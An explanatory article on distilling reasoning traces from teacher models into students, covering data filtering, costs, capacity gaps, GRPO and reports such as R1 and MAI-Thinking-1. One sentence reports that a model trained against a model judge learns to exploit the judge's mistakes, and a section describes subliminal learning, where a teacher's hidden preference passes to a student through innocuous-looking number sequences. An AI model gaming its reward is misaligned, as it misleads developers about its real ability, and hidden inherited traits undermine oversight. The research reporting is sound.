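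Training on long traces improved the student's scores. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned a student on 12,000 traces averaging 11,600 tokens, and it scored 51.4 on average across four tests. They then removed the passages of self-reflection, marked by words such as "wait", which cut the traces to about 330 tokens, and the average fell to 26.3. Because this removed 97% of the text, the drop is evidence for the value of the whole trace more than for the value of self-reflection. In another test, they kept the traces intact but dropped those longer than 8,192 tokens. The average fell from 51.4 to 42.3, though this also left the student with fewer examples and probably easier ones.

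Checking the answers in reasoning traces helped surprisingly little. Developers pay experts for answer keys, among other things, and early open projects discarded traces that ended in a wrong answer. For mathematics, Guha and colleagues compared several filters on training sets of equal size. Student models averaged 41.6 when trained on randomly chosen traces and 40.0 when trained on traces that a GPT model had approved. Filtering code with model-written tests did not help either, so the final recipe does not check answers.

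A plausible reason is that a trace with a wrong answer still contains many sound steps, while filtering tends to remove the hardest problems. But the finding may not hold for larger students. On an earlier version of the data with 114,000 examples, checking lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1 to 64.5.

In some fields, the teacher's most common answer can replace expert labels for choosing which traces to train on. Guha and colleagues had R1 classify 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions as liberal, conservative or neither, five times each. A student trained on the traces that matched R1's majority answer scored 81.9%, while one trained on the traces that matched experts' labels scored 82.8%. The method requires a teacher that is right more often than not and answers short enough to count as votes, so it doesn't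 work for writing contracts or legal memos.

Some filters remove traces for reasons other than correctness. For *Olmo 3*, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger and colleagues removed traces that mentioned other developers, repeated themselves excessively or reflected Chinese political values. They also removed questions that overlapped with the tests they planned to use, as did Guha and colleagues, because a student could otherwise score well by remembering the answers. The pipeline depends heavily on benchmarks with reliable answers, since both teams chose their data by its effect on benchmark scores. People wrote most of the questions in those benchmarks.

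### How many traces a student needs

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which can be very cheap. In January 2025, a group at Berkeley spent less than $450 fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 traces from an early version of QwQ. The resulting model, Sky-T1, roughly matched OpenAI's o1-preview on several mathematics and coding tests.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning traces from Google's Gemini for only 1,000 questions, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. The student scored 50% on the 2024 AIME. It reached 57% with budget forcing, in which they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, so that it continued and often found its own mistakes. *LIMO* (2025) reported 57.1% with 817 examples. According to *Stop Overthinking* (2025), LIMO's questions had to be difficult,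 general and varied in the knowledge they required, and its solutions had to be well organised, explained in helpful steps and rigorously checked.

LIMO argues that the student already has the ability, so a few examples are enough if pretraining has supplied the relevant knowledge and the examples show a good way to use it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise interprets the s1 result as evidence that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained weights. This explanation fits the 2023 critique, which traced the imitators' weakness to their pretrained models, and implies that a follower cannot replace good pretraining with a thousand well-chosen traces.

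Students trained on small sets still score lower than those trained on large ones. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 15.7% on the 2024 AIME. A model of that size scored 50% after training on the 1,000 examples of s1, and another scored 72.6% after training on DeepSeek's 800,000. The small set thus produced about 60% of the large set's gain, though the teams ran the test somewhat differently. When a better teacher, R1, wrote the traces for the same 1,000 questions, the student's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 60%, but its score on the 2024 test did not change.

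Smaller students gained more from additional data. The OpenThoughts group started with 17,000 examples, using Sky-T1's question sources and R1 as the teacher, and its 7-billion-parameter student scored 14.3% on the 2024 AIME. Later versions with 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million examples raised the score to 29.3%, 60.7% and 69%. The last increase came mostly from better choices of questions and teacher, since the set had barely grown.

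Guha and colleagues report that this final student, OpenThinker3-7B, beat DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student by 15 points on the 2025 AIME and 20 points on GPQA. Ettinger and colleagues ran both models in their own test setup and found a similar lead in mathematics, 17 points on the same AIME. But they found DeepSeek's student ahead on GPQA, 54.4 to 47.6, so the claimed lead in science seems to depend on how the test is run.

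Ettinger and colleagues built a still larger set for *Olmo 3*, with about 2.25 million examples. A third were mathematics traces from the OpenThoughts questions, and most of the rest covered code, science, chat and precise instructions. QwQ-32B and R1 wrote most of the answers, and GPT-4.1 wrote many of the tests for checking code. Some of the prompts came from users' conversations with ChatGPT and from volunteers. After fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 73.5% on AIME 2024 and 66.2% on AIME 2025. Its midtraining had already included reasoning traces, so these scores do not reflect the fine-tuning set alone.

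At that point, fine-tuning the model further on traces from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model, made its performance worse. The team still got some use out of Qwen3-32B by pairing each of its answers with one from a Qwen3 model about fifty times smaller, then training Olmo to prefer the larger model's answer. This raised the 2025 AIME score to 70.7%, and reinforcement learning later raised it to 78.1%. Nobody had to compare the answers in these pairs, because the team assumed that the larger model's answer was better. This assumption is a crude substitute for a human preference judgment, but it works when the gap between the two models is wide enough.

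### Open recipes in 2026

Open projects have since moved from questions with short answers to tasks for agents, which use tools and act over many turns. A trace of such a task records the teacher's reasoning, every command it ran and what the computer returned. Little has yet been published about this kind of training data. According to *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to OpenThoughts, DeepSeek's report on its V4 model runs to more than 50 pages but describes the training data in two paragraphs.

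The choice of tasks mattered even more for agents. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 ways of obtaining tasks by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 traces from each. The students scored between 0 and 32% on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. The best tasks for software repair came from SWE-smith, which generates them synthetically. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the best tasks came from questions on a Stack Exchange forum.

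As in the earlier project, the strongest model was not the best teacher. GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model, scored highest on the benchmarks but produced the weakest students of the five teachers tested. The researchers chose GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

Fine-tuning on 100,000 of GLM-4.7's traces raised Qwen3-32B's average score on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. The best previous model trained on open data, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-32B, had reached 40.9% with 264,000 examples. The fine-tuned model scored 54% on the full SWE-bench Verified but only 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the training left it much better at software repair than at general computer work.

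The supply of tasks eventually limited performance. When the researchers sampled more traces for the same tasks, scores stopped improving between 31,600 and 100,000 traces. One of their best sources, a forum about the Tezos cryptocurrency, had only 997 distinct questions. They had a model rewrite these into more than 21,000 versions, and scores began rising again even though the underlying problems were the same. Similar rewriting had made no reliable difference with 10,000 traces, when they still had enough original tasks.

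The final recipe keeps traces with at least five turns, without checking whether the teacher completed the task. The developer therefore doesn't need a verifier, one of the most expensive parts of the environments that data vendors build, until reinforcement learning begins. The traces are also useful as a cold start for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on three benchmarks only from 2.7% to 3.6%. Starting instead with fine-tuning on a modest set of traces brought the average to 15.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.7%.

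Fine-tuning on traces is now only the beginning of a competitive model's training. Lambert writes that a developer with a first set of traces still has a lot of work to do, including generating and filtering more examples and running reinforcement learning at length, before its model comes close to leading open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He expects the first fine-tuning stage to account for a shrinking share of final performance.

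### What a million traces cost

One million traces of 15,000 tokens each would cost $300,000 at the earlier illustrative price of $20 per million tokens. Mercor's 2026 figures imply that an hour of expert work costs a developer $123 to $143, so a million expert-written solutions that take an hour each would cost $123 million to $143 million, more than 400 times as much.

An open-weight teacher can widen the cost gap. Generating the 1.2 million traces of OpenThoughts3 took 22,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. At $2 an hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use for their own costs, that is $44,000, or less than four cents per trace. In 2025, Guha and colleagues spent about $300 on DeepSeek's paid service for each experimental set of 31,600 answers, or roughly one cent per answer.

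A million expert hours is a misleading baseline, though, because no developer would hire sixteen experts to solve each problem separately. One expert solution for each of the 75,000 questions in OpenThoughts3 would cost about $9 million to $11 million, still about 200 times the cost of the traces. A set the size of s1 would take a thousand hours of expert work and cost $123,000 to $143,000, which any serious developer could afford.

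At that scale, the stronger argument for using a model is that people don't produce the same material. A trace of 11,600 tokens is several thousand words long, more than most mathematicians could write in an hour, and few would want to record every failed attempt. The calculation therefore compares the price of an expert's solution with that of a much longer document of a different kind, and it doesn't measure how much a student model would learn from each.

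The price of the traces also excludes most of the cost of finding a good recipe. If each of the 1,000 or so OpenThoughts experiments had required a new set of answers, those answers would have cost about $300,000, several times the bill for the final set. A single training run of OpenThinker3-7B took 25,000 hours on older A100 processors. The developer also has to pay salaries, and may have to commission questions in fields where the web offers few. For agents, the developer also has to pay for the simulated computers in which the teacher works.

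## What a student fails to learn from its teacher

Reasoning traces cost little money to generate, but a student that trains on them will not learn everything the teacher can do. How much it learns depends largely on its size and on how well the traces suit it. It can also pick up traits from the teacher that nobody meant it to learn.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find a formula that predicts how good a student will be. They measured quality by cross-entropy on ordinary text, which is lower when a model predicts each next token better. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining. The formula is:

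Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) · [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/Nₛ^α + B/Dₛ^β)^γ

Lₛ is the student's cross-entropy and Lₜ the teacher's. Nₛ is the student's parameter count, and Dₛ the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the cross-entropy the same student would reach if it trained on the same amount of ordinary text without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured results.

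Everything after the plus sign is the student's shortfall, the amount by which it does worse than its teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains for longer. The factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to reproduce. Suppose a developer replaces a teacher whose cross-entropy is 2.4 with a better one at 2.2, and the student's shortfall grows from 0.10 to 0.35. The student's cross-entropy rises from 2.50 to 2.55, so the better teacher has made it slightly worse. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap.

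*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had looked for a rule that gives the best teacher size for a given student size. Busbridge and his co-authors found that the teacher's size matters only through its cross-entropy. The important quantity is the ratio of Lₜ to L₀ in the formula, which compares how well the teacher has learned with how well the student could learn alone.

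They also found that ordinary training catches up with distillation once the student has enough data or compute. Below that point, distillation is more efficient if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A follower that learns from a competitor's model meets this condition. But the experiments used English web text and the teacher's full probabilities, so a follower cannot use the formula to choose which closed model to buy reasoning traces from.

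### Traces that are too hard for the student

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found a similar problem with reasoning traces. They had two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models solve the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. One model wrote long traces in which it checked and revised its work, and the other wrote short, direct solutions. The researchers fine-tuned students on one set of solutions or the other and averaged each student's scores on five mathematics tests.

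| Qwen2.5 student | After long traces | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, while larger ones learned more from long traces. The smallest student also learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from one with 72 billion. Small models that specialised in mathematics had less trouble with the harder material, so a lack of background knowledge may be part of the problem. Mixing one long trace with every four short solutions raised the 3-billion-parameter student's average to 45.9, higher than its average with either type alone.

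A 7-billion-parameter student can also get worse if the training set is small and difficult. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one on R1's traces for the 1,000 questions of s1, a training set that had greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter student. The smaller student's average on competition mathematics fell from 24.6 to 16.6, or to 16.3 when they trained it on only R1's final written solutions.

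The researchers then split those solutions into steps. At each step, the student generated its own reasoning and received a reward for how closely its next step matched R1's. This raised the average to 27.6, so the solutions contained something useful that the student could not learn by copying them token by token. A much larger set of traces can also help, as it did for the 7-billion-parameter students of the OpenThoughts project.

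Some of the evidence for a mismatch is weaker than it looks. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiment of Li and colleagues and added each student's score before distillation. In most cases, the student scored higher before training on either teacher's data, so the original comparison had mostly measured which data lowered the score less. The original experiment had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed the hard ones that only the stronger teacher could solve.

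Kajitsuka and his co-authors then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and built each teacher's training set from every problem it got right. Distillation now helped on most tasks. Small students still tended to do better with the weaker teacher on eight of eleven tasks when the teachers differed in size, but on only two of ten when the teachers differed in trace length. When one teacher was much better at a task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's. Most of these results come from single runs on small tests, but they support the practical rule of first checking that distillation helps at all and then preferring a clearly stronger teacher.

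### Testing whether a student can continue a trace

In *Beyond Imitation* (September 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues proposed a way to test a trace on a student before training. They show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and let it finish four times from each point. Their measure, prefix recovery, is the share of these 12 attempts that reach the right answer.

In the problem about 7 to the power 2026, the first quarter of a trace might list the endings 07, 49, 43 and 01. A student with high recovery would identify the cycle and divide 2026 by 4, while one with low recovery might need a trace that includes the remainder to finish.

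On the same 1,000 solutions, average recovery was 71.0% for a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for one with 4 billion. The researchers chose half of the solutions because they expected them to be hard to continue, so the averages depend partly on that choice. On that half, recovery rose from 48.0% for the smallest student to 84.8% for the largest.

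When the smallest student saw only the first quarter of a solution, it recovered hard solutions 66 percentage points less often than easy ones. When it saw three quarters, the gap was 23 points. It could often do the final calculation but got stuck on the steps leading to it.

Students gained more from matching a teacher's probabilities when recovery was low. With a teacher one size larger, the 0.6-billion-parameter student gained 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics and the 1.7-billion-parameter student gained 2.6. The 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing, and the 8-billion-parameter student lost a point. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two larger students were trained with LoRA, which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

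A developer could use the test to find traces that need rewriting or splitting into smaller steps. The traces with the highest recovery may not be the best, though, because a student that can already finish a solution has little left to learn from it.

### More reliable answers to the same problems

A student can score higher by solving new problems or by more often solving those it could already solve sometimes. Researchers separate the two with pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@n, the share it solves at least once in n attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

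Suppose a test has two problems, and a student solves the first in 50% of its attempts and the second in 2%. Its pass@1 is 26% and its pass@100 is 93%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in 0.1%. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@100 falls to 55%.

In *Solving Without Stopping* (September 2026), researchers from the University of Luxembourg and elsewhere distilled Qwen3-8B on-policy into three smaller Qwen3 models. The students answered directly in one mode and wrote a long reasoning trace first in the other. The table averages results from three mathematics tests, with 32 or 48 attempts at each problem.

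| Student | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@n before | pass@n after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, direct | 42.7% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| 1.7 billion, direct | 29.4% | 44.0% | 64.6% | 72.5% |
| 0.6 billion, direct | 4.8% | 32.8% | 51.2% | 59.3% |
| 4 billion, with reasoning | 53.2% | 65.1% | 76.8% | 85.5% |
| 1.7 billion, with reasoning | 35.8% | 39.2% | 66.4% | 62.8% |
| 0.6 billion, with reasoning | 23.8% | 29.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |

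Every student became more reliable after distillation, but pass@n changed by less than nine points in either direction. At most an eighth of each student's gain in pass@1 came from problems it had never solved before distillation. On every test, the distilled student's pass@1 stayed below its pass@n from before distillation. On-policy distillation seems mainly to have made students more consistent on problems they could already solve some of the time.

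This limit has exceptions. On the 2026 AIME, the 4-billion-parameter student's pass@n with reasoning rose from 40% to 70%, or nine more problems out of 30. Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter student also improved on this kind of measure. The limit therefore seems strongest for the smallest students.

The small students also failed to learn when to stop. Within the first ten steps of training with reasoning, the smallest student went from ending its reasoning in 58% of its answers to 11%. After training, about a quarter of its unfinished answers contained the correct value, but it kept writing. The teacher's scores did not correct this, because when the student kept writing without finishing a solution, the teacher would also have continued at almost every point.

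*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 1,024 attempts per problem and found that the effect of distillation depends on the subject. One mathematics student solved more 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt (pass@1 rose by 7.8 points) but fewer when given 1,024 attempts (pass@1,024 fell by 16.7 points). Most of the mathematics comparisons showed this kind of reversal. None of the code comparisons did, and the gains in code often grew with more attempts. The paper also proves that a reversal can happen even if the teacher is better at every problem.

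The drops in mathematics scores may overstate the loss of ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of problems. A distilled student whose answers vary less makes fewer lucky guesses.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text can help a student solve problems it otherwise couldn't, because the text can contain steps the student would never try. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student with the model it was fine-tuned from, and the student solved more problems at every number of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) found the same for the 1.5-billion-parameter student. Given 256 attempts at each problem, that student solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME, while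 its starting model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512 attempts.

To find out why, Kim and colleagues trained another student on a teacher's solutions to only those problems that the starting model had already solved at least once. This student was more accurate than the starting model when each had one attempt at a problem, but no better when each had many. They concluded that distillation increases the range of problems a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge. The evidence fits that conclusion, but DeepSeek's training set was more than 25 times as large as theirs, so the amount of training could explain part of the difference in results.

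Greater reliability is still valuable to a follower, because on long tasks it can amount to a new ability. An agent that gets each step right 70% of the time completes only 3% of ten-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 60%.

### Smaller gains outside the training data

Distillation teaches facts less well than methods. Ge and colleagues also distilled two teachers trained for factual questions into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The share of questions the student answered correctly in one attempt rose from 9.5% to only 10.5% with one teacher and 10.7% with the other. The share it answered correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose more, from 29% to about 38%, but people who ask a factual question want the right answer the first time. The gain was probably small because a fact about one person rarely helps with questions about another, whereas a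 way of solving equations applies to many problems.

The results for software are also uneven. Deng and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a version fine-tuned on agents' traces. Fine-tuning raised the share of faults repaired from 5.8% to 8.4% when the model was given the file that needed changing, but only from 3.2% to 4.2% when it also had to find the file. The larger student trained on GLM-4.7's traces also had uneven results, so more data does not remove the problem.

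Students do apply some of what they learn to new questions. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines distilled models' answers to unseen mathematics and science questions. For each sentence, it compares the probabilities assigned by the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. It attributes a sentence to the teacher if the teacher assigned it a much higher probability than the original student did.

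Such sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where a model analyses the question and plans its approach. Many later sentences were ones that both models had been about equally likely to write before distillation made the student more likely to write them. In DeepSeek's smaller students, these reinforced sentences were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. This suggests that fine-tuning on traces can reinforce a student's bad habits along with its good ones, although it doesn't show that those habits caused the mistakes, since hard questions may produce both.

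A follower therefore needs training examples from every field it cares about.

### What the student inherits unintentionally

A student learns its teacher's errors along with its skills. Busbridge and colleagues warn that it can also pick up the teacher's biases, even when the distillation text is unbiased, because it copies the teacher's probabilities. More visibly, if the teacher's answers mention its name or its developer's, the student may learn to give them as its own. This is a good reason to remove such mentions, as Ettinger and colleagues did for *Olmo 3*.

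The teacher's safeguards are less likely to carry over. A set of mathematics and coding traces contains few or no refusals of dangerous requests, so the student gets little training in refusing them. If the teacher's developer blocks harmful prompts with a separate filter, the student cannot learn that filter from the teacher's answers. The student's developer therefore has to add its own safety training.

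Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of inheritance in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the experiment:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
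3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The result is worrying for developers because nobody could find the preference by reading the training data. Cloud and colleagues obtained this result reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and with an open-weight Qwen model.

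The newer experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. It was strongest when the matrices that LoRA adds were of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, an instruction placed before each conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt.

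These findings don't rule out the risk. Many developers use LoRA to reduce training costs, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results with its models remain unexplained. The teacher was a copy of the student with an added instruction, so the setup resembles a developer training on its own model's outputs more than a lagging developer training on a competitor's.

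### Whether imitators are harder to steer

Microsoft AI trained a reasoning model without using outputs from other companies' models. Its announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, argues that a model that inherits its abilities from a teacher is hard to steer, because it stays tied to the teacher's design choices and "struggles to adapt to new situations".

Microsoft AI gives no measurement to support this claim. It reports that people preferred its model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, but this doesn't test the claim because the comparison didn't include a distilled version of the same model. The company also promotes the model partly on the clean origin of its data, so it has a commercial reason to criticise distillation.

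The studies above give only indirect, mixed evidence on whether distillation ties a student to its training examples. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student was poor at ordinary requests, as one would expect if it does. But in the *Olmo 3* experiments, a student became much better at following precise instructions once its training set included examples of them. At least part of the problem therefore comes from a narrow training set, which a developer can broaden. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on a teacher's traces and the other on its own attempts at the same tasks, and compare how well they follow unfamiliar instructions.

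## Reinforcement learning without a teacher

A follower with no stronger model to copy can still train its model on the model's own attempts, if there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. In mathematics and programming, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which requires questions and a way to check the answers but no written solutions. Without a teacher's traces, the model has to discover by trial and error the methods they would have contained.

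### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, each update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at each question. DeepSeek used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
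3. The developer compares each reward with the others in its group. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The update makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a model tries four times to find the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026. One attempt gives the right answer, 49, and the others give 07, 07 and 43. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If two attempts had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one.

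GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model. With ρ for the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, the update tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the update gains nothing by raising a token from a right attempt above 1.2 times its old probability. A KL penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself. PPO, an older algorithm, estimates the expected reward with a second model of similar size. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

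### When every attempt fails

If all four attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average. The formula then divides zero by zero, and developers set each advantage to zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will produce at least one right answer in about 15% of groups of 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 625 will contain a right answer, and the developer still pays to generate the others.

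A cold start fixes this by raising the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. If fine-tuning on a few worked traces raises the rate to 20%, about 97% of groups contain at least one right answer. This probably explains why the small agent model in the OpenThoughts-Agent project barely improved with reinforcement learning alone but improved considerably when fine-tuning came first.

The traces for a cold start can come from people, a stronger model or the developer's own model. A developer can also start with easier questions and move on to harder ones as the model improves. A teacher is most useful for tasks that the developer's own model almost never completes and that have no easier version.

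### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek tested how far a model could get without a cold start, meaning fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning. It trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO for 10,400 updates to produce R1-Zero. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. During training, the model's reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and began to include checks of earlier steps and attempts at other approaches.

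The base model already got about one in six AIME attempts right, so the verifier had correct answers to reward from the beginning. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

R1-Zero required no demonstrations, but DeepSeek still needed questions whose answers could be checked reliably. Its reasoning set had 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically. It also avoided using a trained model to judge answers to these reasoning tasks, because it had found that the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

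R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces and followed instructions poorly. For R1, DeepSeek therefore built a cold-start dataset from R1-Zero's own traces. It sampled traces for thousands of questions and kept the correct, readable ones. Annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more using those as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on this dataset and continued with reinforcement learning.

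| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (precise instructions) | AlpacaEval (ordinary requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Base model after the cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, after further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

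R1 is barely ahead of R1-Zero in mathematics and behind it in science. R1's extra training stages mainly made it better at programming and much better at ordinary requests.

The second row also shows roughly how much a teacher helps. A few thousand traces raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the gain R1-Zero made over 10,400 updates. The traces were available only because of that earlier training.

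### One 32-billion-parameter model, trained two ways

DeepSeek also compared the two methods directly. It trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, code and science using only reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 updates. It fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 examples it had made with R1, without any reinforcement learning.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
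|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that small models relying on reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones. The result shows that a 32-billion-parameter model could become much more capable than it had through its own trial and error. It doesn't show the limit of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek tried only one recipe at this size, and developers have since improved the method.

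Distillation can beat reinforcement learning even with far fewer traces. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a base model distilled on just 920 examples clearly outperformed models trained by reinforcement learning from scratch. The distilled model more often tried a second approach or commented on its own progress, and reinforcement learning did little to increase either behavior. On this account, the teacher mainly provides ways of working that a small model seldom tries by itself.

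### MAI-Thinking-1

*MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report on the model of the same name, describes the largest published test of training without another company's model. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text, more than half of them code. Microsoft added no text written by language models and tried to remove any in its sources. Midtraining used another 3.55 trillion tokens, selected from the same collection.

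Microsoft then trained three specialist models with a modified form of GRPO. The first specialised in science, mathematics and competitive programming. Microsoft built more than 5 million training examples for it from millions of textbooks, papers, forum discussions and competition archives, along with problems bought from vendors. The hardest portion had over 550,000 questions with answers. Another 160,000 programming problems came with test cases. When Microsoft's strongest solver usually disagreed with a question's answer key, a judge compared the two answers without knowing which was which, and Microsoft dropped the question if the judge preferred the solver's.

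The second specialist learned software engineering and tool use. Microsoft started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub and kept the 4.87 million that were linked to a reported issue and met its other conditions. For each, an agent tried to build a working copy of the software in which tests could run. After several rounds of checks, 265,617 tasks from 94,044 repositories remained. Microsoft also generated 130,000 tool-use tasks in more than 150 simulated settings, such as travel booking.

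The third specialist learned to be helpful and safe. Its rewards came partly from a model trained only on the preferences of human annotators, whom Microsoft hired through several vendors. Experts also wrote some of the instructions for it to follow. Microsoft avoided distilling other companies' models but still bought a good deal of human data. It also used other models as tools, for example using one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to find documents with similar content so that it could remove duplicates.

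The training method depended on problems of the right difficulty. The model first made 16 attempts at each problem, and Microsoft discarded the problem if fewer than 5% (in practice, none) or more than 80% succeeded. For each remaining problem, Microsoft collected a full group of 128 attempts and trained on the problem only if between 10% and 80% were correct. This filtering gives the model no direct training on problems it hardly ever solves, though such a problem can qualify later as the model improves.

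Microsoft distilled its own models during training. Early runs sometimes became unstable and collapsed. When one did, the company fine-tuned a fresh copy of the midtrained model on about a million successful traces from that run, then resumed reinforcement learning. It used the same method to carry its progress over to newer base models. Traces from several late points in a run worked better than traces from the final model alone, possibly because they were more varied.

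Finally, Microsoft fine-tuned one model on traces from all three specialists, then ran a short round of reinforcement learning. A follower uses the same technique, but Microsoft's teachers were all its own models. A frontier developer can repeat this cycle of self-training many times.

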